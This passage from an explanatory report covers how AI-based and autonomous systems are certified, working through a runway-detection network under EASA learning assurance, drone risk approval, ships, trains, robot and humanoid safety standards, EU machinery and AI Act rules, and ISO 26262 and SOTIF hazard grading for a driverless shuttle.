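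A neural network can pass this check whether or not it works. Its code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add numbers. Each line traces to a requirement to do that arithmetic, and processing a single camera image can execute nearly every line. The network's ability to recognise a runway depends on perhaps millions of learned numbers, called weights, and no engineer can say which requirement any one of them serves. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the American engineering society SAE International and the European aviation equipment standards body EUROCAE, identifies this as the gap in current certification. The machine develops the low-level design, and people cannot trace that design directly to the function's purpose.

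### EASA's levels and the state of its rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how much it leaves to a person. The levels below come from EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators. The runway examples are hypothetical.

| EASA level | Role of the AI | Example with runway detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts landing videos after the flight |
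| 1, assistance | Supports a person's perception, analysis or decision | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2, cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Guides the autopilot while the pilot watches |
| 3, advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands a cargo aircraft with nobody aboard |

EASA's levels do not match the SAE levels for cars. A person in an SAE Level 3 car must be ready to take over, whereas an EASA Level 3 system may operate with nobody available to do so. The EASA level is also separate from the DAL, since a system that only advises the pilot can still cause a crash if its advice is wrong but convincing.

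EASA published its first draft rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. They adapt the European AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the draft rules cover systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses.

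A second proposal is meant to apply this general framework to each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave its date as 2026, but it had not appeared by September. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the whole rulemaking task, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from pilot licensing to ground handling.

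Level 3 is further from becoming law. EASA explores it in Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, released in June 2026 and opened for comment until 12 August. The document also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. Concept papers are non-binding guidance, but they can still affect individual approvals. EASA was already applying earlier ones in 2023 through special conditions, which are extra requirements for products with features that the existing rules did not foresee.

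The industry standard is late as well. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it jointly under two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324, and in August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026. The first SAE ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to DAL C. It leaves out human factors and information security.

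The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States prefers to work with applicants before writing guidance. Luettig and colleagues describe one framework it supports, the Overarching Properties, under which an applicant may propose its own method of showing that the specified behaviour is what people want, that the product matches the specification, and that anything extra in the product is harmless. If a runway detector also reacts to straight motorways, for example, the applicant would have to show that this is harmless. The framework leaves more room for new techniques than a fixed list of objectives, but it requires the authority to judge more case by case.

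### One function through learning assurance

EASA addresses the tracing problem with learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. Aviation Today (2021) quotes the agency as saying that the main challenge is to guarantee that training on sampled data will generalise to "unseen operational data".

A visual landing guidance system can use a camera in the aircraft's nose and a neural network that marks the four corners of the runway in each image. Ordinary software then uses the corners to calculate whether the aircraft is on the correct approach path. According to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, EASA and the Swiss start-up Daedalean completed a joint project on visual landing guidance.

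The developer starts by defining the function and its limits. For example, a neural network might mark the runway to give pilots a cross-check on their instruments, but only at paved runways, by day, with at least 5 km of visibility, and between 3 km and 300 metres from the runway. If it marks the wrong place, the pilot still has the instruments and a view outside, so a safety assessment might rate the failure as major, which requires development assurance level (DAL) C. If the same network were the only guidance for an automatic landing, an error could be catastrophic and the function would need DAL A, which is beyond the scope of the draft ED-324.

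These limits partly replace the tracing used for ordinary software. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of Proposed Issue 03, explains that EASA treats the operational domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Since nobody can show which requirement produced an output, the developer can instead show that the output arose under conditions for which the developer had evidence.

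The data then have to represent those conditions. If the camera spreads 2,000 pixels over 40 degrees, a 45-metre-wide runway 3 km away is only 43 pixels across, so the developer needs many images of small, distant runways. The images also need to include wet surfaces, low sun, patched concrete and parallel taxiways that look like runways. Accurate labels matter as much as varied images, because if a person marks a corner two pixels out at 3 km, the network learns an error of about 2 metres. The developer might use another AI tool to draw the labels. EASA holds that such a tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but that it does if a safety-related activity relies on the output unchecked.

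The developer divides the images into a training set, a validation set for tuning the network and a test set. It is safer to keep all the images from any one airport in the same set. Consecutive frames from one approach are nearly identical, so if the images were split at random, the network could score well by memorizing the airport.

During training, the developer records the data, settings and resulting behaviour so that others can check the process and repeat it acceptably well. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) includes this condition in its list of evidence.

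Verification has to show that the network generalises, meaning that it performs adequately on data it has not seen. An average error of half a metre at the training airports and 4 metres at the test airports would suggest that it has learned features specific to the training airports. A good overall score can also hide poor performance in particular conditions. A network that fails on 100 of 100,000 test images succeeds 99.9% of the time, but if all 100 failures are among the 500 images of wet runways in low sun, it fails on 20% of those.

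Robustness is a separate property, meaning that a raindrop on the lens, slight blur or thin haze should not make the marked corners jump. EASA's MLEAP research project looked for practical ways to test robustness, generalisation and the completeness of data.

The trained network must run on the aircraft's computer, often with less precise numbers to save memory. Rounding can change its output, so the developer tests the network again on that computer. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA draws a W, in which the first V covers data and learning and the second covers implementation. DO-178C still governs the ordinary software around the network.

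The pilot's part needs evidence too, and EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, calling systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. A strict reading of that would exclude most deep neural networks, because learning assurance provides evidence of their performance but not a full account of how they reach an answer. The objection is much stronger for a system that recommends a diversion, which the pilot may have no quick way to check, than for the runway display, where the pilot can see whether the outline lies on the runway.

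Luettig and colleagues tried the process on a small system that identifies which lamp someone has connected to an aircraft's electronics. An error in the cabin lights would at most be a nuisance, but mistaking another device for a lamp and powering it could start a fire. The researchers met key certification objectives, but many of EASA's objectives did not apply because they were written for systems with a human user. The researchers also judged that EASA's guidance lacked detail on how to meet its objectives.

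No feasible set of test images could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, which helps to explain the cap at DAL C. Networks may still be used in critical functions, because aviation's system development guidelines can allow a lower level for one component if an independent component, developed to DAL A, also protects against the catastrophic outcome.

Proposed Issue 03 contains a more contentious way to lower a system's assurance level. According to mefby, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its level reduced by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The argument for this is that current rules set the level by the harm a system might do, without crediting it for accidents it might prevent. A runway display that stops crews from lining up with a taxiway, for example, could well save lives. But the developer would have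 to prove the benefit with evidence of how well the system performs, and a lower level would require less of that evidence.

### Approving a drone flight by its risks

A drone operator can often get permission with much less evidence about the design than full certification requires. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed, starts with where the drone will fly. European operators use it for flights too risky for the simplest rules but not risky enough to require certification.

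The operator first finds the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size, its speed and how many people live or gather below. A drone 2 metres across that flies at up to 30 metres per second is in class 4 over farmland with 30 people per square kilometre, and in class 6 over a town with 2,000 people per square kilometre. A parachute lowers the class by one if the operator can show that it reduces the harm of a crash.

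The next step is to place the flight in one of four air risk classes, a to d, according to how likely the drone is to meet a crewed aircraft. Low flights in uncontrolled airspace normally start in class b over the countryside and class c over a town. The operator may lower the class by avoiding busy places and times, and must then show that the drone or its pilot can avoid any remaining traffic.

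A table combines the two risks into a level from I to VI, which sets how much evidence the operator needs on matters such as maintenance, training and the drone's design. A parachute lowers the farmland flight from level III to II and the town flight from V to IV. In the European Union, level V requires a type certificate for the drone, while at level IV EASA verifies the design through a lighter procedure. A parachute can therefore remove the need for a type certificate, although it does not improve the drone's decisions. The operator must also show that the drone will stay out of neighbouring areas if something goes wrong.

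A type certificate covers a design wherever its owners fly it within its limits, whereas a SORA approval covers one operator's use of a drone under stated conditions. Another operator with the same model needs its own approval. The method suits cases where keeping the drone away from people can replace detailed evidence that the drone itself is safe. It depends on an accurate estimate of how many people are below, and a map of where people live would miss the crowd at a Saturday market.

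### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships because its existing conventions largely assume a crew on board. A June 2025 roadmap scheduled adoption of a voluntary version for May 2026. Countries that register ships may use the voluntary code as a basis for approval or ignore it. The roadmap also scheduled adoption of a mandatory code by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032.

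The code sets goals rather than prescribing detailed designs. The applicant describes the ship's operational envelope (the maritime counterpart of the operational design domain, or ODD) and the fallback states the ship will enter when it cannot continue normally. Every ship must have a human master who is responsible for it, though the master need not always be aboard.

Classification societies, the private bodies that check ships for owners, insurers and governments, supply some of the detailed guidance. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) covers how to assess such systems and separates the roles of the provider and the deployer.

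Ships on the open sea are not fenced off from other traffic, but they usually have time to react. Two ships 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots have ten minutes before they meet, so a master on shore can be of real help in avoiding a collision, unlike the shuttles' remote operators. Ships have much less time in ports and narrow channels, and approval for a fixed route can restrict where and when they enter them. Stopping is a poorer fallback for a ship than for a shuttle at the kerb, since a ship without power in a storm may drift onto rocks.

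### Trains

Driverless metros have carried passengers since the 1980s, mostly without needing to recognise pedestrians. IEC 62267, the international safety standard for automated urban rail, applies to trains on an exclusive guideway, which is track not shared with other traffic. The signalling system tracks each train and keeps the next one out of an occupied section. This requires reliable position and speed measurements and reliable brakes, all of which engineers can specify in advance.

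The remaining gaps in the barrier between people and trains are mainly at stations. Paris put screen doors along the platforms of its driverless line 14, while Nuremberg left its platforms open and installed sensors that detect people on the track. In both cases, the metro company handles the hazard with equipment at known places, so the train does not need software that can interpret a street scene.

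EN 50126, the European standard for railway reliability and safety, sets out a process that runs from a system's concept to its disposal. A risk can be acceptable because the design follows a recognised code of practice, compares well with a similar system already in service, or has a risk that is explicitly estimated to be low enough. A new metro, for example, can be compared with similar lines that have run for decades. For the most critical functions, the rail standards set targets of between one in 100 million and one in a billion dangerous failures per hour, close to aviation's target.

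Safety is harder to prove once the train leaves the protected track. A regional train at 120 km/h that brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared needs nearly 700 metres to stop, often further than a camera can see around a bend. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* describes a case study of a driverless regional train in which researchers had to deal with wrong labels, differences between synthetic and real images, and robustness. The runway detector has the same problems, but runways are easier to recognise because international standards fix their markings and airports keep their surroundings clear.

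The town cannot fence off twelve streets for its shuttles, but it could remove the parking bays on the station road. Without parked cars in the way, a child would be visible on the pavement before stepping into the road, and the developer could give the shuttle more time to slow down. The approval would depend on the town keeping that space clear, because a single delivery van could hide a child again.

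## Certifying robots and other autonomous machines

Factories have long kept robots behind fences, with gates that cut the power when opened. Many robot safety standards still rely on these two measures. But a robot that hands parts to a worker cannot be behind a fence, and cutting the power makes a two-legged humanoid fall over.

### Finding the right standard

A manufacturer starts with ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machines. It first defines the machine's limits, meaning its purpose, its users, where it will work and how people might foreseeably misuse it. It then lists the hazards in every phase of the machine's life, including cleaning and repair. For each hazard, the manufacturer estimates how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. The likelihood depends partly on how often people come near the hazard and whether they could get out of the way.

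If a risk is too high, the maker must first try to change the design, for example by fitting a weaker motor. Guards and protective devices come next, and warnings last, so the maker cannot rely on a warning label for a crushing hazard that a weaker motor would have removed.

Detailed requirements for particular machines, such as how a robot arm must stop, come from type-C standards rather than ISO 12100. Each type-C standard covers one kind of machine. ISO (2025) explains in its standard for industrial robots that a type-C standard takes precedence where it differs from a more general one. The maker therefore has to find the type-C standard that fits, largely by reading the exclusions.

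| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Risk assessment for any machine | Detailed requirements for particular machines |
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 (2025) | Industrial robots and their integration, in workplaces closed to the public | Hazards of moving around; homes; robots that serve the public; medical and military robots |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that need active control to stay upright |
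| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Industrial workplaces |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright | Homes and other non-industrial places; road vehicles; robots that an operator steers all the time |

ISO 3691-4 clearly covers a driverless truck that carries pallets through a warehouse. If the maker mounts a robot arm on the truck, the arm must also meet ISO 10218, but neither standard fully covers the combination. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and finds that the new scope excludes mounting robots on driverless trucks or mobile platforms.

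Existing robot safety standards fit humanoids poorly. In a reader's comment below The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), Akshay Chalana points out that the standard's definition of an industrial robot includes arms on a mobile platform. On that reading, ISO 10218 can apply to a factory humanoid's arms but not to its walking. According to the proposal for a new standard in BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, neither ISO 3691-4 nor ISO 13482 fills this gap.

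### The robot as an incomplete machine

ISO 10218 has two parts because a robot arm on its own has no task. Part 1 treats the arm as "partly completed machinery" and is mainly for the manufacturer. Part 2 is for the integrator, the firm that gives the arm a tool, a program and a place in the factory. The same arm may be harmless holding a foam pad and dangerous holding a knife, so the integrator has to assess the finished application regardless of what the manufacturer has already shown.

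The 2025 edition widened the integrator's task. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Part 2 used to cover the robot system (the robot, its tool and surrounding equipment), but now covers the robot application, which also includes the workpiece and the task program. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative, so the marketing label "cobot" is a poor guide to safety.

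In return, the manufacturer must provide more information. The 2011 edition required general information on how well the safety-related controls perform. Hartmann and colleagues report that the manual must now specify every safety function in full, including its integrity level and rate of dangerous failures. The integrator needs these figures to calculate whether the whole application stops reliably enough.

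European law divides the work in a similar way. The manufacturer of partly completed machinery supplies a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists both among the law's annexes. Whoever completes the machine then declares that the whole machine complies with the law. This arrangement works well as long as someone notices when the application changes. If a factory switches the arm from handling cardboard boxes to handling sheet metal, the old assessment no longer covers what the robot does, even though the robot itself hasn't changed.

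### How much contact is acceptable

An integrator can let people and robots share a space in several ways. The robot can slow down and stop as someone approaches, or move only while a worker guides it by hand. A third method, power and force limiting, lets the robot touch people but limits how hard. The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. ISO has moved most of that specification's requirements into Part 2 of the new standard.

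The specification distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps a body part against something, from transient contact, in which the body part can recoil. The 2016 limit for a hand is 140 newtons in quasi-static contact, about the weight of a 14 kg object, and 280 newtons in transient contact.

Pressure has a separate limit of around 190 newtons per square centimetre on the back of the hand. A flat gripper that presses with 140 newtons over 2 square centimetres stays within this limit at 70 newtons per square centimetre, but a narrow edge that applies the same force over half a square centimetre exceeds it at 280.

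The specification converts a force limit into a speed limit by modelling the body part as a mass on a spring. The highest permissible speed is v = F/√(μk), where F is the force limit in newtons and k is the stiffness of the body part in newtons per metre. The term μ equals 1/(1/m₁ + 1/m₂), where m₁ is the mass of the body part and m₂ is the mass of the moving robot.

Suppose the arm has an effective mass of 12 kg. The model gives a hand a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, so with a limit of 280 newtons the arm may hit it at up to 1.35 metres per second. The chest has the same force limit and is softer, at 25,000 newtons per metre, but its mass is 40 kg, so it recoils much less and the arm may hit it at only 0.58 metres per second. The specification permits no transient contact with the face or skull, so the integrator has to keep the arm away from people's heads.

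The limits draw on tests of when healthy adult volunteers began to feel pain. That is a reasonable basis for ISO 10218, which assumes that everyone near the robot is a working adult, but a weaker one for a nursery or a care home.

### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

Suppose a company builds a humanoid robot, 1.6 metres tall and weighing 60 kg, to carry trays of parts in a factory. An ordinary emergency stop would cut power to its motors and make it fall, whereas one of the town's shuttles can stand at the kerb with its battery disconnected. If the robot toppled as stiffly as a pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, roughly twelve times the speed at which the arm described above is allowed to touch a person's chest.

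Machinery standards generally assume that a machine is safe without power, but a walking robot needs its motors and balancing software running to stand still safely. Ding, Cui and colleagues call this mismatch the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). The Siemens researchers built a test cell to identify which part of a humanoid's stopping system engineers cannot yet certify.

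The cell measured about 3 metres by 1.5 metres and held a Unitree G1 humanoid, which carried small cubes along a conveyor. A light curtain, which detects anyone who breaks its beams, guarded the open side. When someone broke a beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a command by radio, and the robot stopped and remained standing. The light curtain and the controller were certified components.

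Ding and colleagues compared this cell with a Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop. The reference design ends in two contactors, heavy switches that cut the power. Because engineers know how often such switches fail, they can calculate that the whole chain has about 7 dangerous failures per billion hours, low enough for the highest grade in machinery safety. They can do the same calculation for the humanoid's light curtain and controller. But the humanoid uses a program on its ordinary onboard computer and the maker's own balancing software instead of contactors, and nobody has established a dangerous failure rate for either.

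The humanoid is also slow to stop. The light curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, but the robot takes between 0.3 and 1 second to come to a stable halt. If it is in the middle of a step, it has to put its foot down first. Braking harder may not help, because stopping too abruptly can make the robot fall.

The researchers put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds. Safety engineers assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so the light curtain would have to be nearly 1.8 metres from the hazard, more than the short side of the cell. Even that may be too close, because 1.1 seconds fits the radio delays the team measured, up to 39 milliseconds, but the system allows delays of up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost. The longer delay would raise the total to nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance to about 2 metres, without any allowance for a robot walking towards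 the person.

When Ding and colleagues interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, the robot reached a stable stand within 1.3 seconds every time. That is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of fifty would also usually pass all twelve trials. The researchers do not claim that the complete system is certifiable, and they recommend slow walking and physical protection against falls until someone can establish how often the balancing software fails.

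### The draft standard for balancing robots

Most existing robot standards assume that robots are fixed in place or stable without active control, according to a study group of the engineering association IEEE (2025). ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for industry. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. Like ISO 10218, it applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access.

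It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. This would rule out a humanoid that an operator steers all day, but not one that walks by itself and calls a remote operator only when it gets stuck, although both would fall equally hard.

The standard was still a draft in June 2026, when ISO listed it at stage 30.20, at which committee members comment on the text. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, reports that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. According to a guide described in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), ISO had by September published none of the five texts the guide examined on the safety of humanoid and legged robots. A second part of ISO 25785, on integrating these robots into applications,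 will follow.

For now, the maker of a humanoid robot has to work from ISO 12100, borrow from ISO 10218 for the arms and justify the safety of the rest of the design. The simplest defensible solution is to keep people farther away than the robot can fall or walk before it stops. That means putting the robot behind a fence, which restores much of the case for using ordinary industrial robots, since they are easier to certify.

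### From the factory to the home

If the company sells the same humanoid to help an older woman at home, ISO 13482 applies instead of ISO 10218 and the draft ISO 25785-1. The company also no longer has an integrator, the specialist firm that assessed the finished application in the factory. Nobody does that assessment in a private home, so the manufacturer has to anticipate hazards such as stairs, pets and visiting children.

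A robot also cannot keep a protective distance of 2 metres from someone it is helping out of a chair. If its balancing software fails, cutting the power could drop 60 kg of machinery on that person, and leaving the power on might be no safer. A wide wheeled base would reduce the hazard but prevent the robot from climbing stairs. ISO 12100 ranks that kind of design change above a warning in the manual.

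ISO is revising its 2014 standard ISO 13482, and the revision was moving into final approval in May 2026. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticises the revision for lacking binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for hazards that arise between a person and a robot. The person and the robot affect each other's behaviour, which can create hazards that a test of the robot alone would miss. For example, a woman who has learned that the robot stands firm may begin to lean on it, and one day it may step back to keep its balance.

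Lee also asks whose way of walking the standard should treat as normal. Older people are among the main intended users, but the groups that write the standard do not systematically include them.

There is a reasonable case for leaving numerical limits out. The factory limits work because the people are healthy adults and the tasks are known. Homes vary far more, and Lee accepts that restricting domestic robots to factory-like conditions would make them less useful. A force limit low enough to protect fragile skin might prevent the robot from catching someone who stumbles. Limits based on today's few models could also be a poor fit for the next generation.

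This is a better argument against universal limits than against common test methods. A standard could, for instance, describe how to push a robot in mid-step and record how and where it falls, without setting a pass mark, so that buyers and authorities could compare models. The complaint about enforcement is weaker, because standards are voluntary and governments are responsible for enforcement. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, so a committee writing such tests would have limited research to draw on.

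### The European Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, the company may sell its humanoid before any of these standards is ready. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The consultancy IBF Solutions notes that some older guides give 14 January, the date before a correction.

EU law sets essential health and safety requirements that every machine must meet. A machine that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the Union has officially recognised for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026), an entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), links the planned European version of ISO 25785-1 to the Machinery Regulation. Until the Union recognises that version, the maker of a humanoid robot must show directly that the robot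 meets each requirement.

Most manufacturers can assess their own machines before adding the CE mark, provided they compile a technical file and control their production. Machines in six higher-risk categories need an outside assessment, in which an independent body may examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each machine.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists vehicle lifts and some cartridge-operated tools among the six categories. Two others cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in.

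The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning in use, or also those that learn during training and then stay fixed. Most deployed systems stay fixed after training. Suppose the humanoid uses a neural network to detect people and stop, and the maker freezes the network before sale. The maker may assess the humanoid alone if the term covers only systems that keep learning in use, but an independent body must assess it if the term also covers fixed systems.

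The narrow reading fits the words better, since a frozen network no longer evolves, but it would exempt systems that are still hard to check. A frozen network's behaviour is at least as hard to trace to written requirements as that of a runway detector in aviation. The balancing software raises the same question if it uses a trained network, because the safe stop depends on that software. A cautious maker would have an independent body assess both.

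### Moving machinery out of the AI Act

The answer also affects the maker's duties under the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As passed in 2024, the Act classed an AI system as high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of one, and product law required an outside assessment of that product. High-risk systems must meet requirements in areas such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A narrow reading of "self-evolving" could therefore exempt a frozen network from both the outside assessment and the high-risk duties.

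The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, it delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk rules do not apply directly.

The European Commission must instead add requirements that reflect the AI Act's to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under powers that a law gives it. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block these acts. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act where these exist.

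Supporters of the change want to spare makers two overlapping sets of rules for the same machine. Without it, a maker of automatic forklift brakes would have to show compliance with both laws. Rules written for machinery can also address the ways machines fail, and the Omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A wider motive is competitiveness. Bracy's *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam* quotes Commission president Ursula von der Leyen as saying that AI "can help Europe close its competitiveness gap".

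In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue against the Omnibus change on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and does not brake. The forklift leaves no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication and that standards cannot create protections missing from the law. A recital in the Omnibus supports their point about duplication. It describes the AI Act as complementing product rules "without duplicating them" and lists ways for companies to combine their assessments.

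The unions' claim that the change leaves a temporary gap needs some qualification. The high-risk duties for AI in products had not yet begun to apply, so workers lost future protection for a time rather than protection they already had. The Machinery Regulation also requires machinery with self-evolving behaviour to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. But those records are for authorities checking conformity, so they would not necessarily help the forklift driver or a safety representative. A frozen network might again fall outside the rule.

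A more serious concern is that the Commission may not write the requirements for machinery on time. For AI in a lift or a toy, the AI Act's duties will apply in August 2028 without further legislation, unless the Commission has limited some of them because lift or toy law already gives equal protection. For machinery, the corresponding duties will exist only if the Commission has written them and neither Parliament nor the Council has objected. The risk is realistic, since the AI Act itself was delayed partly because standards were not ready on time. Applying the AI Act directly to machinery until the new requirements took effect would have avoided this risk and still given makers a single set of rules in the end.

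## Analysing hazards and writing the safety case

The UN rules will require the shuttle's developer to submit a safety case. A complete case for a driverless vehicle covers many hazards, but one example, the shuttle failing to brake for a pedestrian, is enough to show the process.

### Finding and grading the hazard

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts look for hazards by applying a list of guidewords to each of a system's functions in turn. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for NHTSA, used seven guidewords to examine steering, braking and lane-centring systems. If the function is a shuttle's braking for pedestrians, "loss of function" means that the shuttle drives on, and "less than intended" means that it brakes too gently. "Not requested" means that it stops when nobody is in its way,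 and the car behind may hit it.

Brewer and colleagues also used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats the vehicle as a set of controllers that issue commands. For each command, analysts work out when giving it, or failing to give it, would be dangerous. This can reveal hazards that do not begin with a broken part, which an analysis of braking failures alone would miss. Pulling over after a collision, for example, is usually sensible, but it can be dangerous. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath.

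Under ISO 26262, analysts grade each hazard by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). A shuttle that fails to brake can hit a child at 40 km/h, so the severity is S3, which covers fatal injuries and injuries the victim may not survive. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure could cause harm, not how often the failure happens. The shuttle meets pedestrians on almost every trip, so the exposure is E4. The hazard's overall grade then depends on controllability, which is whether anyone can prevent the harm.

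| Controllability | Meaning | Grade with S3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | At least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm | ASIL B |
| C2, normally controllable | At least 90% could | ASIL C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% could | ASIL D |

In the standard's full table, when all three classes are 1 or above, the sum of their numbers determines the ASIL. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management.

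Suppose the developer first sold its pedestrian detector as an aid for bus drivers. An attentive driver who sees the pedestrian will brake whether or not the detector works, so the hazard might be rated C1 and graded ASIL B. The shuttle uses the same detector, but nobody on board has a brake pedal, and the remote operator's command would come too late. The child might jump back, but the developer cannot count on that. The hazard is therefore rated C3, and the grade rises to ASIL D.

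Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability at Levels 4 and 5, so they assumed C3, the most cautious choice. They rated insufficient steering by a lane-centring system ASIL B with an attentive driver, and ASIL D with an inattentive driver or at Level 3 and above. Insufficient braking caused by a brake fault was ASIL D even with a driver, because a driver cannot stop a car whose brakes do not work. The shuttle's brakes therefore need no higher grade than an ordinary car's, but removing the driver raises the grade of the cameras, computers and software that decide when to brake.

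At ASIL D, random hardware failures that violate the safety goal should occur less than once in 100 million hours, compared with once in 10 million at ASIL B. The town's fleet runs for about 122,000 hours a year, so the ASIL D target allows one such failure in about 800 years. As in aviation, the target covers only parts that break and excludes errors made by a working computer, such as identifying a child as a litter bin.

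A developer may meet an ASIL D requirement with two independent elements, each developed to ASIL B. The runtime monitor is an obvious candidate for the second element. But if the monitor and the main software use the same camera, low sun can blind both, so they are not independent and the developer cannot justify the lower grade.

The developer also has to decide what the shuttle does after a fault. Many steering and braking systems hand control back to the driver. Brewer and colleagues found that handing back control may not be an appropriate safe state at higher levels of automation, so the shuttle has to keep enough steering and braking to reach the kerb.

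ISO is revising the standard, but *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* was still a working draft in March 2026. Omnex, a training and consulting firm, gives the second quarter of 2028 as the publication date in its *Automotive Standards Update* (2026). Until then, developers have to use the 2018 edition and justify their own treatment of controllability.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with faults and assumes that the intended function is safe. Its companion ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are either insufficiencies of specification, such as the rule that let the shuttle pass parked cars at 40 km/h, or performance insufficiencies, which are technical limits such as a camera that cannot pick out a dark coat against a dark hedge.

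An insufficiency may do no harm for years, until a triggering condition activates it. Koopman and Widen report that a robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked only the front half and drove into the back half, although its sensors had detected both. The triggering condition was a bus that bends in the middle, and the insufficiency was in how the software tracked it.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas. The examples of unknown scenarios below are ones the shuttle's developer has not yet thought of or met in testing.

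| Area | Scenario | Shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A pedestrian crosses 40 metres ahead in daylight |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A child steps out 10 metres ahead as the shuttle passes parked cars at 40 km/h |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | The detector does not recognise a person carrying a mattress |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | The detector correctly recognises a person in a carnival costume |

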